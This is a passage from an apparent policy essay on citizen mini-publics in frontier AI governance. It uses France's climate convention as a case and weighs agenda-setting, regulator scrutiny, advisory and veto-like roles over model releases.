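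Politicians, not voters, had the final say on the proposals from France's convention on climate. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter". Germann and colleagues report that the government rejected 53% of them and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, leaving about 10% intact. Landemore counts at least a quarter as having become law, and credits the convention with France's most ambitious climate law to that point. The two counts may treat altered proposals differently, but most proposals failed on either count.

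### Which role suits frontier AI

Setting the agenda is probably the best use of mini-publics in frontier AI governance. When few voters are asking how much risk of mass death is acceptable, legislators can avoid the question for years. A law could let a mini-public send them a proposal on such a question and require a recorded vote within, say, 90 days. Legislators would be free to reject the proposal, for example if the group's views were unrepresentative, and voters could see how each legislator had voted.

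Mini-publics could also scrutinize a regulator. Each year, a new group could question officials and companies about the rules for releasing models, then publish its conclusions before the legislature renewed the regulator's powers. Members would need advisers whom neither the regulator nor the companies had chosen, and perhaps access to some confidential test results. They could review the general rules, but a group that meets over several weekends would be too slow to examine every model.

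An advisory role is the easiest to arrange, but officials can ignore advice with few consequences when the public isn't paying attention. The advice would be more useful if the law required officials to answer each recommendation by a fixed date. Their answers should give reasons that journalists and campaign groups could challenge.

Giving a mini-public the final decision is much harder to justify. Its members might not resemble the public, voters couldn't remove them, and nobody could correct a mistake about an irreversible release. Letting the group delay such a release until elected legislators had voted on it would be easier to defend, because it would give citizens a way to contest the decision, as Pettit recommends, without letting 60 people settle it. The group would have to exist already, since recruiting one takes months and a company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.
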